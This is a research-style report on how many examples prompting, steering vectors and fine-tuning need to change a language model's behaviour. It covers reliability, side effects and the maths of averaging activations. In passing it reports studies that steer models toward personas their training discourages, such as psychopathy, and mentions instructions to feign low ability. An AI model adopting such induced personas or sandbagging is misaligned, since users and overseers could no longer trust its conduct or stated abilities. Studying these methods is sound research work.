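# How many examples it takes to control a language model's behaviour by prompting, steering and fine-tuning

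## What counts as an example, a reliable effect and a side effect

A large language model is a program that continues text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer the way they want. There are three main ways to change how the finished model behaves: write something into its input (prompting), alter the numbers it computes while it runs (steering), or train it some more (fine-tuning). Each can use examples of the desired behaviour. The number needed matters because good examples of some behaviours are expensive to write, and hardly any examples of others exist.

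Admitting uncertainty is a useful example of a behaviour to control. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, use the question of which city is the 29th largest in England. A model can answer "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". Suppose a developer wants the model to hedge, or to say "I don't know", whenever its answer would otherwise be a guess.

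### Input, activations and weights

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list using the tokens that came before, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token. These lists are the model's activations. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer revises the lists. They stay the same from one question to the next, while the model computes new activations for every input. A typical model with seven billion weights has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each token's list, according to Zhengxuan Wu's *On representation steering* (2025). *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies the three methods by what they change. Prompting changes the input, steering changes the activations and fine-tuning changes the weights.

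In prompting, the developer puts an instruction before the user's question. The instruction in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, tells the model to reply "I don't know" when there is too little evidence for a definite answer, and it contains no examples. A prompt can also include demonstrations, which are sample inputs paired with the desired outputs. For instance, it could show two unanswerable questions, each followed by "I don't know", before the real question.

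**Steering.** Ji and colleagues collected questions that a model had answered with heavy hedging and questions that it had answered flatly. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, averaged them within each group, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length one, is a steering vector v. While the model runs, the program replaces each activation h with

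h + α·v

where α is the steering strength. A positive α made the answers more hedged and a negative α made them less so. A vector built by subtracting averages is a difference in means. In trained steering, an optimisation procedure (gradient descent) finds the direction or the strength instead, and leaves the weights frozen.

In **fine-tuning**, the developer adjusts the weights until the model gives higher probability to the desired answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled a model's answers, inserted words such as "possibly" or "likely" according to how well repeated answers agreed, and trained the model on the edited text. Many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. A change to the original weights is harder to undo than a steering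 vector or a prompt.

### Reliability and side effects

Reliability is the share of relevant inputs on which the model behaves as intended. In this report's running example, the relevant inputs are questions to which the model has no good answer, and the intended behaviour is to hedge or decline. Ostermann and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean stable behaviour across repeated trials and varied inputs. A reliability figure is specific to the set of inputs used to measure it. Earlier research reviewed in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to abstain often fail to do so in other domains, so a model that is 90% reliable on trivia questions may be much less reliable on medical ones.

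A side effect is an unintended change in quality, ability or safety that the intervention causes. When the intended behaviour is admitting uncertainty, the obvious side effect is needless hedging. The *AbstentionBench* prompt raised abstention with little loss on answerable questions. In *Dr. No* (2026), which mainly concerns models that answer questions about images, a prompt with the same purpose greatly improved results on one test's unanswerable questions, but accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed. Both prompts used zero examples, but only the first would satisfy a developer who cares about the answerable questions.

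A refusal is a success if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, and a side effect if it would have answered correctly. Ji and colleagues applied their vector to answers that a detector had flagged as likely errors, with a strength that varied by question. Averaged over three sets of trivia questions, the share of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's answers that were wrong but sounded sure fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. The rise in refusals includes both successes and side effects, so the drop of about two points in correct answers is a cleaner measure of harm.

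Other side effects are less related to the target behaviour. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts and measured the loss on eleven scores, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. They divided each loss by that score's range and averaged the results, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. This average can hide a large loss on one score. If one score falls by 55 points and the other ten stay the same, the composite is only 0.05, so a developer who needs to protect a particular ability should set a separate limit on its loss.

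### The smallest sufficient number of examples

With both measures in hand, the question "how many examples does it take?" has a definite form. Let R(n) be a method's reliability when it receives n examples, and S(n) its side effect in the same run. Then

n\*(r, s) = the smallest n for which R(n) ≥ r and S(n) ≤ s.

Both conditions must hold at the same setting. A steering vector that is reliable at high strength and harmless at low strength qualifies only if it is both at some single strength. If no n satisfies the conditions, n\*(r, s) does not exist.

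R(n) plotted against n is a learning curve. The invented figures below give two of them, with side effects in percentage points.

| Examples | Steering: reliability | Steering: side effect | Fine-tuning: reliability | Fine-tuning: side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 4 | 30% | 3 |
| 100 | 70% | 4 | 78% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4 | 88% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 76% | 4 | 93% | 5 |

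Which method needs fewer examples depends on the required reliability, r, and the largest acceptable side effect, s. If a developer wants 60% reliability and accepts a side effect of up to 10 points, steering needs 10 examples and fine-tuning needs 100. At 75% reliability with the same side-effect limit, steering needs 1,000 and fine-tuning still needs 100. If the limit is then lowered to 5 points, steering still needs 1,000, but fine-tuning needs 10,000. Steering can't reach 85% reliability with any number of examples, because its reliability levels off at 76%.

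Learning curves also cross in practice. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review that covers machine learning in general, reports a comparison in which the curves of competing algorithms crossed in 15 of 36 cases.

Yang and colleagues measure sample efficiency differently, dividing the improvement at n examples by the improvement the same method reaches with the full data. This can mislead, because a weak method that peaks early scores well. In the invented table, steering has 89% of its full effect at 100 examples and fine-tuning has 79%, although fine-tuning is more reliable at that point. The measure is useful for learning whether more data would help a given method, but not for choosing between methods.

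*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021), an older study, comes closer to measuring n\*. It fine-tuned a small language model on classification tasks with and without a worded task description. For each accuracy level that both versions reached, it compared the number of examples they needed, then averaged the differences. The description reduced the number needed by about 3,500 on one large task and about 280 on a smaller one, but increased it by about 420 on another. The average leaves out accuracy levels that only one version reached, where n\* does not exist for the other.

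The word "smallest" also needs some caution, because more data can make a learner worse. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) collects such cases, and Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found another in *Human or Synthetic?*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to summarise posts, using preference pairs labelled by people, and counted how often a judge model preferred its summary to a reference. The figure fell from 41% before training to 33% with 76 pairs and 20% with 230. It recovered to 42% only with 6,000 pairs, and reached 53% with 12,000. If r is 40%, the untrained model already qualifies and n\* is zero, yet a developer who then added 3,000 pairs would get 31%. For such curves, the useful number is often the n beyond which the conditions keep holding. The same Qwen model also did better within a few hundred dollars' worth of model-written pairs than it ever did on the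 human-labelled ones. If r were set at that higher level, the human-labelled curve would be recorded as "never reaches r", which in practice means that it stayed below r for as much data as anyone paid for.

Finally, R(n) depends on which n examples the developer happens to have. To measure this, Yang and colleagues drew five different training sets of 24 labelled texts for each behaviour and computed the standard deviation of the improvement. An average across draws can reach r even when many individual draws fall short. A developer who will collect only one set of examples and deploy the result should therefore require r in, say, nine draws out of ten, which will make n\* larger.

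### Why one example is not worth another

The methods do not even take the same kind of example.

| Kind of example | One unit, for admitting uncertainty | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled prompt | A question, marked as answerable or not | Steering |
| Contrastive pair | A hedged answer and a flat answer to one question | Steering |
| Demonstration | A question and a hedged answer, placed in the prompt | Prompting |
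| Prompt-completion pair | A question and a hedged answer, used for training | Fine-tuning, trained steering |
| Preference pair | A question, two answers and a mark on the better one | Fine-tuning |

A demonstration and a prompt-completion pair can be the same text, so their counts can be compared directly. Counts of other kinds of example are harder to compare. Yang and colleagues used 72 contrastive pairs per behaviour for most methods, which they count as 144 labelled texts in their analysis of sample size.

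Labels tend to be cheaper than completions. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* that a prompt needs one label, while a completion needs many tokens. Their method uses up to 200 labelled prompts and ten prompt-completion pairs per task. The saving is smaller for preference labels. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, paid about $0.0023 for GPT-4o to write a completion to a school mathematics problem and $0.0011 for it to give a preference label. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per completion and $0.67 per preference label. A completion therefore costs roughly one to two times as much as a preference label.

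Who wrote the example matters far more. Human-written examples are composed by a person for the purpose. Model-written examples come from a language model prompted for the behaviour, or from a program that edits a model's output, as with the hedges inserted by Eikema and colleagues. Naturally occurring examples turn up in ordinary use without anyone asking for them, such as a logged conversation in which a model expressed uncertainty, and the effort of collecting them depends on how long one has to search. Many examples are mixtures, such as a human-written question with a model-written answer, and these should be labelled according to who wrote the part that shows the behaviour. Preference pairs also need a note of who judged them.

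Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled preference pair at $1.30, and that of a pair written and judged by models at one to two cents. On helpfulness data, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 model-written ones. Which kind works better can depend on whether they are compared by cost or by number. The model-written pairs did as well or better at every budget where the researchers trained on both. But for two of the three models they trained, human-labelled pairs did better at equal numbers: 10,000 of them, at $13,000, beat the best result from model-written pairs, nearly 10,000 of which can be bought for $100. Steering can need almost no human work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a procedure in which a person supplies the name and description of a character trait and a model writes the contrasting prompts from which the vector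 is computed.

### Examples that nobody counts

Someone also has to choose the steering strength, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) or the wording of the prompt, usually by trying several options on further examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that these further examples should count towards the total. By that count, a vector built from ten contrastive pairs, with a strength picked on fifty more questions, has used sixty examples. When Perez and colleagues chose among prompts using only five examples and no extra data, the chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt chosen with held-out data, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best.

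Recent steering studies still borrow settings this way. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the full evaluation set, which they acknowledge may inflate the results, and kept it when they cut the training data to as few as six texts. Borrowing may not always change the results much. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trained steering vectors on three examples and scored 0.438 with settings taken from the full-data experiments, compared with 0.433 with settings tuned afresh for three examples. This is reassuring for a developer who has good settings from a similar behaviour, but it is little help with the first behaviour of its kind.

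Of the three methods, prompting relies most on training examples that aren't counted. Wu notes that an instruction with no examples works because developers have already trained models heavily to follow instructions. Raghavendra and colleagues told a base model, which had received only the initial training on text, to solve mathematics problems step by step in a set format, and it often replied with just a word or phrase. "Zero examples" therefore means zero beyond those used to train the starting model. Steering and fine-tuning also benefit from earlier training, so a fair comparison of n\* has to start from the same model for every method.

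## Prompting: from a written instruction to many demonstrations

A model can follow an instruction without examples because training has linked descriptions of behaviour to the behaviour itself. Suppose a prompt begins with "If you are not sure, say so." The model's attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so they can draw on that sentence at every later token, and hedged answers become more probable. The effect ends when the developer removes the sentence.

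In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) measured how well an instruction alone controls the emotion in a model's answers. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo, now an old model, 80 questions and told it to answer with a given emotion, such as naming the capital of France with disgust. Without the instruction, 55 of its answers were neutral and 23 joyful. With the instruction alone, the match between requested and detected emotions scored 0.738 out of 1. Adding six human-written demonstrations, one per emotion, raised the score to 0.785. But six demonstrations by a different author, answering a different question, lowered it to 0.645, and six model-written ones lowered it to 0.605. All 60 human-written demonstrations together scored 0.742, about the same as the instruction alone. Sahler and Jentzsch chose their best prompt using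 the same 80 questions, so 0.785 is probably a little high.

Language models process demonstrations partly differently from written instructions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the attention heads (units within an attention layer) that matter when a prompt describes a task with those that matter when it demonstrates the task. The two sets partly differed, and heads important for instructions often played only a minor role for demonstrations.

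Demonstrations convey form most easily. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models wrote a controller's radio messages, with or without the full transcript of another flight as a demonstration. The transcript made the wording of eight models slightly more like real transmissions, but a judge model's quality ratings did not change significantly. For style, a description can work about as well as demonstrations. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a Qwen model imitate 50 bloggers and measured how similar its text was to theirs. Similarity was 0.508 when the model saw five of a blogger's posts, 0.502 when it saw a style profile it had written from up to ten posts, and 0.484 when it had no information about the blogger. Two different human bloggers score 0.626 on the same measure, so neither method produced a close imitation.

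### Three demonstrations for an untuned model

URIAL, a prompt that Lin and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known attempt to control a base model with very few demonstrations. It contains a set of rules for a helpful assistant and three questions with answers, about renewable energy, a sum involving hair clips and how to deep-fry a turkey. Each answer has a greeting, a series of numbered points and a friendly closing.

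*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. On the first questions, URIAL raised the score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 6.25 to 6.95, while Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 8.27. URIAL's rules made no significant difference, so the gain came from its demonstrations. The answers in the demonstrations mattered more than the questions. With a Mistral base model, the three answers alone scored 6.94, against 6.99 for the complete pairs. Moving each answer to the wrong question cut the score to 5.04, below the 6.52 the model scored with no demonstrations.

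The researchers then drew more demonstrations at random from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 model-written question-answer pairs. MT-Bench scores on the first questions rose with the number of demonstrations, then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30. Llama's scores declined slightly with more than 100. Scores also levelled off early on AlpacaEval 2.0, a larger test that measures the percentage of 805 answers that a judge prefers to GPT-4-Turbo's, adjusted for length.

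| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 (base) | Llama-3.1-8B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

For Mistral, a single demonstration produced three-quarters of the largest gain. Adding one demonstration chosen from 100 candidates raised Llama's URIAL score from 6.95 to 7.61, about as high as any number of randomly chosen demonstrations did. However, the search scored every candidate on the MT-Bench questions, so choosing that demonstration took far more data than the prompt contains.

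Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base models on SkillMix examples, using from 3 to all 4,000. On first questions, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well with Mistral up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama, prompting was ahead between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. Fine-tuning also improved answers to follow-up questions, but adding demonstrations made them worse, eventually worse than the base model's. Prompting might therefore suit a developer who needs only single answers, but no number of these demonstrations may be enough for conversations. However, the demonstrations all showed a single question and answer. When the researchers extended the three URIAL demonstrations to two turns, Llama's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

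URIAL lowered the scores of a model that already follows instructions. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 averaged 7.55 over both turns with an empty prompt, 7.48 with the rules alone and 7.21 with the full URIAL prompt. Random SkillMix demonstrations also lowered its scores slightly. The model's own way of answering was probably already better than the style it copied from the prompt. Almost everyone now uses instruction-tuned models, so this result matters more in practice than the gains on base models.

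### What demonstrations do for newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that demonstrations add little when a model can already do the task. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8% of a set of school problems without demonstrations and at most 74.1% with human-written worked solutions. A Qwen model fell from 88.6% to at most 83.4%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions mainly help recent models put answers in the expected format. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), models that reason at length before answering did better with one worked solution than with several. On *FewMMBench* (2026), a test with images and text, demonstrations gave instruction-tuned models marginal gains at best, while some base models gained more than ten points,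 the same contrast that Zhao and colleagues reported.

However, instruction tuning does not always make demonstrations redundant, even on familiar tasks. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that without worked solutions in the prompt, instruction-tuned models did worse on school mathematics than their base versions, by as much as 32.67% for Llama3-70B. They caught up only when the prompt included worked solutions.

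Demonstrations can still help a lot when they supply something the model lacks. *QCalEval* (2026) asked models to classify plots used in calibrating quantum computers. With five labelled demonstrations instead of none, Gemini-3.1-Pro's score rose from 44.4 to 84.7 and Gemma-4-31B's from 49.2 to 81.5. All five Qwen3.5 models did best with one demonstration and got worse with more. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot. It stood a frame against a pen holder in 13 of 20 attempts with a single annotated demonstration, compared with 1 in 20 without it. On a second task, fitting a gear between two others, it succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts with or without a demonstration. The demonstration got the agent to bring the gear to the right place and lower it, but that was rarely enough to fit it.

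Hundreds of demonstrations seldom do much better than ten. On algebra tasks, Gemini 2.0's performance levelled off at around 10 demonstrations and mostly declined beyond 50, according to *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025). *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that 250 to 400 demonstrations gave worse results than a few on mathematics and science questions, partly because the model made more formatting errors. On predictions from tables of data, *MachineLearningLM* (2025) found that going from 8 to 512 demonstrations improved GPT-5-mini by about 4.7% and o3-mini by 1.8%. The researchers' own model, trained specifically to learn from many demonstrations, gained more than 15% over the same range, so the benefit of extra demonstrations depends partly on training.

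Anthropic's advice to developers has changed accordingly. An older guide, *multishot prompting*, recommended three to five examples and said more would improve performance. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) warns that examples of tool use restrict the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. The company cut over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding product for these models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Much of what it cut was rules and repetition, so the figure does not isolate the effect of examples. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, still ranks examples among the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since a developer may want the same format for every answer but not the same approach to every problem.

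### Demonstrations as evidence

Why does one behaviour appear after a single demonstration and another only after fifty? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, answer with Bayes' rule. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses about the text it is continuing: c, that the speaker has the target behaviour, and c′, that the speaker does not. After a prompt x,

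log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, which the model brings from training. The second is the evidence in the prompt. If every demonstration counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier experiments had found that later demonstrations count for less, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues let it grow as N^(1−α). They also argue that a steering vector shifts the log odds by a fixed amount for each unit of strength, whatever the prompt contains. This gives

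log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where b is the prior log odds, γ is the weight of the evidence, m is the steering strength and a is the vector's effect per unit of strength. (The symbol α, used earlier for steering strength, here sets how quickly demonstrations lose value.) The probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve: it rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. The behaviour becomes as likely as not when the log odds reach zero, at

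N\* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For a higher target r, the log odds must reach log(r/(1−r)) instead.

Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 2% of the questions it cannot answer. This is its base rate, the frequency of the behaviour before any intervention. The prior odds are 2 to 98, so b = log(2/98) = −3.89. If we assume for illustration that γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is √N. It has to reach 3.89, which requires N ≥ 15.1, so the developer needs 16 demonstrations. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and targets, and for a steering vector that adds 2 to the log odds.

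| Base rate | 50% reliability | 90% reliability | 50%, with steering | 90%, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| 2% | 16 | 38 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 83 | 25 | 51 |

A behaviour that is 20 times rarer needs only three times as many demonstrations to reach a rate of 50%, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the odds. The same steering vector reduces that number by 12 at a base rate of 2% and by 23 at 0.1%. The reduction is larger for the rarer behaviour because the vector replaces the last demonstrations in the prompt, and each of these has less effect in a longer prompt.

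Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas that its training discourages, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. Each demonstration was a yes-or-no question about whether the model would make a certain statement, answered as the persona would. They varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128, combined each number with a range of steering strengths and averaged over 100 random prompts. As the formula predicts, the model needed fewer demonstrations when steered towards the persona and more when steered away from it. They then fitted a, b, γ and α to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and observed values of N\* was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.97 for a Gemma model and 0.91 for a Qwen model. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few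 demonstrations.

This is strong evidence that demonstrations and steering add up on the log-odds scale, at least for yes-or-no answers and moderate steering strengths. At high strengths, the model's answers drifted towards chance however many demonstrations the prompt held. The formula is less useful for planning, because a developer with a new behaviour can measure its base rate but does not know γ or α. Bigelow and colleagues estimated their values from experiments with up to 128 demonstrations. The formula also predicts a rise towards 100%, so it cannot describe the plateaus and declines in the previous section. It concerns which behaviour a model adopts, whereas many of those tests measured how well a model performs a task it has already understood.

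The account also suggests that some written instructions are weak because they oppose the model's training and so start from a lower b in the formula. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) distinguishes instructions that agree with a model's training, such as formatting rules, from those that oppose it, such as feigning low ability. Zhu and Zhu (2026) found a small instance of this difference in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Models often put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. An instruction to do so worked well, but an instruction to write the answer in plain text was less effective than steering.

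### Between a prompt and a vector

If prompting and steering move the same log odds, one might be able to stand in for the other inside the model. Zhu and Zhu show when this is possible for a single attention head. The head gives each earlier token j a weight a_j = exp(q·k_j/√d) and outputs the weighted average

o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j

Here the query q is a list of numbers computed from the current token, the key k_j and value v_j come from token j, and d is the length of the key. Adding a prompt token p adds a_p v_p to the numerator and a_p to the denominator. Steering can give the same output by altering an existing token t so that its weight is a_t + a_p and its value is (a_t v_t + a_p v_p)/(a_t + a_p). Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector that does this exists if some change to the token's activation can alter its weight without altering its value. The match stays exact for a family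 of other queries, and outside that family the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from it. Longer prompts are harder to match. The proof covers one layer and holds the other activations fixed, so it does not show that prompts and vectors are interchangeable in a running model.

It did suggest an experiment, which Zhu and Zhu call prefix steering. They applied ordinary difference-in-means vectors only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. In one case, a model steered at a single token wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse a request for drug-synthesis instructions. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of steering every token, with less loss of ability. Steering every token was still stronger in some cases.

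Zhao and colleagues had seen something similar with URIAL, which noticeably changed a base model's next-token probabilities only over the first few tokens of an answer. A natural explanation is that the opening words lead the model to continue the behaviour. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't establish whether this effect comes from the words or from the altered activations behind them.

Prompts can also generate the training data for a steering vector. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) combines each of 20 questions with five instructions that call for a trait and five that call for its opposite, which gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 for its opposite. It discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction, and trains the steering to imitate the rest. This method needs no hand-written demonstrations, but the model must already follow the instructions at least some of the time.

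### Limits of prompting

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the number of demonstrations. When Sahler and Jentzsch marked off the question with hashtags, quotation marks or tags, the score of their instruction fell from 0.738 to between 0.527 and 0.700. Changing the order of the demonstrations barely affected the score. Adding demonstrations does not reliably reduce such variation. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models three demonstrations of very simple instructions. The share of acceptable answers rose for 12 of them, and the gap between a model's lowest and highest results narrowed for only 10. Larger models did not consistently benefit more.

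Prompt length also limits how many demonstrations can help. About 50 SkillMix demonstrations fill the 32,000-token context window of Zhao and colleagues' Mistral model. Newer models have far larger windows but may not use them well. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) tested translation into languages with little training data, using models that accept a million tokens. The gains began to level off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, and quality fell as the prompt approached the maximum length.

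The developer also pays for the prompt on every call. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, a 32,000-token prompt costs 3.2 cents per call, or $32,000 over a million calls. The developer can lower the bill by storing the computation for the unchanging part of the prompt, or by having a model condense many demonstrations into a short written guide, as in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*. Fine-tuning can go further by building the prompt's effect into the weights.

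There is less evidence on how a prompt's effect fades over a long conversation. URIAL raised the Llama base model's score by 0.70 on first questions but by only 0.14 on follow-ups. Two-turn demonstrations worked, however, which suggests that the original ones fell short because they showed only single exchanges, not because their effect wore off. Anthropic recommends inserting reminders into very long conversations. For Claude Fable 5.1, it advises developers who want several tool calls made at once to repeat that instruction after every round of tool results. These recommendations are not measurements, but they imply that one instruction at the start is not always enough, even for recent models.

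## Steering vectors computed by averaging activations

A steering vector takes up no room in the prompt and can act on every token of an answer. To build and use a difference in means for admitting uncertainty, a developer would:

1. Collect n contrastive pairs, each with a hedged and a flat answer.
2. Run the model on both texts of each pair and record the activation at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer.
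3. Subtract the flat answer's activation from the hedged answer's.
4. Average the n differences to get the vector v.
5. Try several layers and steering strengths on further questions and keep the best combination.
6. Add α·v to the activation at that layer for every token the model then writes.

For 100 pairs, the first four steps take 200 runs of the model and no gradient descent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes an early version that used a single pair, "Love" and "Hate". Later versions averaged over hundreds of pairs.

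The average of the differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so the vector is the same however the developer pairs the hedged answers with the flat ones. Using the same questions in both groups helps because the topic information in the activations then largely cancels out. Ji and colleagues used different questions in the two groups, which leaves more topic information in the vector unless the groups are large enough to average it out.

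### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose the difference for pair i consists of a direction μ that all pairs share, plus noise that comes from the wording and topic of that pair:

d_i = μ + ε_i

The average of n differences is μ plus the average noise. If the noise terms are independent and have a mean of zero, they partly cancel. Let σ² be the average squared length of one pair's noise. The squared length of the averaged noise is then about σ²/n, so its length shrinks as 1/√n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, noise is usually almost at right angles to μ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of v is therefore about |μ|² + σ²/n, and its cosine with μ (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is about

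|μ| / √(|μ|² + σ²/n) = 1/√(1 + k/n), where k = σ²/|μ|².

If k is 25, the noise in a single pair is five times as long as the signal. The table compares this case with a much less noisy behaviour, for which k is 3.

| Pairs | Cosine, k = 3 | Cosine, k = 25 | Unrelated push per unit of intended push, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
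| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

The last column matters most for side effects. Adding α·v moves the activation by α|μ| along μ, however many pairs were averaged, and by √(k/n) times as much in unrelated directions. A vector from one noisy pair can therefore move the activation as far along μ as intended and still ruin the answer by moving it too far in unrelated directions.

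A few dozen pairs can be enough because the developer is estimating only one direction, and the model already has the abilities that direction draws on. The number of pairs needed depends on the total noise relative to the signal, so 4,096 dimensions do not require 4,096 examples. However, the number rises steeply as the cosine approaches 1. A cosine of c needs n = k·c²/(1 − c²) pairs, which for k = 25 is 107 pairs for 0.90, 231 for 0.95 and more than 1,200 for 0.99.

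The derivation assumes that the pairs are independent draws from one kind of text, and that the noise has a mean of zero and is spread over many directions. Real pairs can violate all of these assumptions. If every hedged answer in the set begins with "Hmm", the average will include a direction for "Hmm", and adding more pairs of the same kind won't remove it. The "true direction" μ is the average over an unlimited supply of such pairs, which may not be the direction that best controls the behaviour.

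Published guarantees support the rate but not the particular numbers. *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (2023), which concerns a different problem, bounds the error in an estimated difference between two group averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the length of the error vector is at most a constant times σ√(log(4d/δ)/(n·p)), where σ here measures the spread of the data, n is the number of samples, d is the number of dimensions and p is the smaller group's share. This bound also shrinks as 1/√n.

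Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, prove a finite-sample bound for measuring the effect of steering. They steer one attention head and measure how far this moves a later head's activations along that later head's own steering vector. They average the movement over questions and divide it by the standard deviation of the later head's unsteered position on that vector. Their theorem gives a number of questions sufficient to estimate this ratio to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number grows as 1/ε², the same rate again. But the theorem takes both steering vectors as given, so it does not bound the number of contrastive pairs needed to compute them. The bound is also very conservative. At 95% probability, one of the theorem's conditions alone requires more than 1,000 questions, even in the most favourable case.

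### How quickly real vectors settle

Braun measured convergence on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, with 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each covers one trait, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. In a contrastive pair, the same question appears twice, once followed by the answer that shows the trait and once by the other answer, each given as a letter or word. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 at each size, and compared the vector from each subset with the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

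These figures slightly overstate how close the vectors are to the true direction, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Under the assumptions above, the expected cosine between the vectors from n pairs and from all N pairs is √((1 + k/N)/(1 + k/n)). For k = 25, this gives 0.92 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, whereas the cosines with the true direction would be 0.89 and 0.93. Braun's curves therefore suggest that k is about 25 or lower for most of these traits.

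The lengths of the vectors support the same conclusion. A single pair's difference was on average about twice as long as the final vector in the datasets that responded best to steering, and more than four times as long in those that responded worst, because their differences pointed in conflicting directions and cancelled out. If the ratio of these lengths is r, then k is roughly r² − 1, which gives about 3 for the best datasets and over 15 for the worst. By the formula, reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 13 pairs for the best datasets and more than 60 for the worst. Consistent with this, Braun found that the vectors for the more steerable datasets settled faster.

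A developer can make a similar estimate from a small sample, using k ≈ (r² − 1)/(1 − r²/n). If 20 pairs (n = 20) give a ratio of 3 (r = 3), k is about 15, and the developer should plan for about 60 pairs. If r² is close to n, the vector from that sample is mostly noise.

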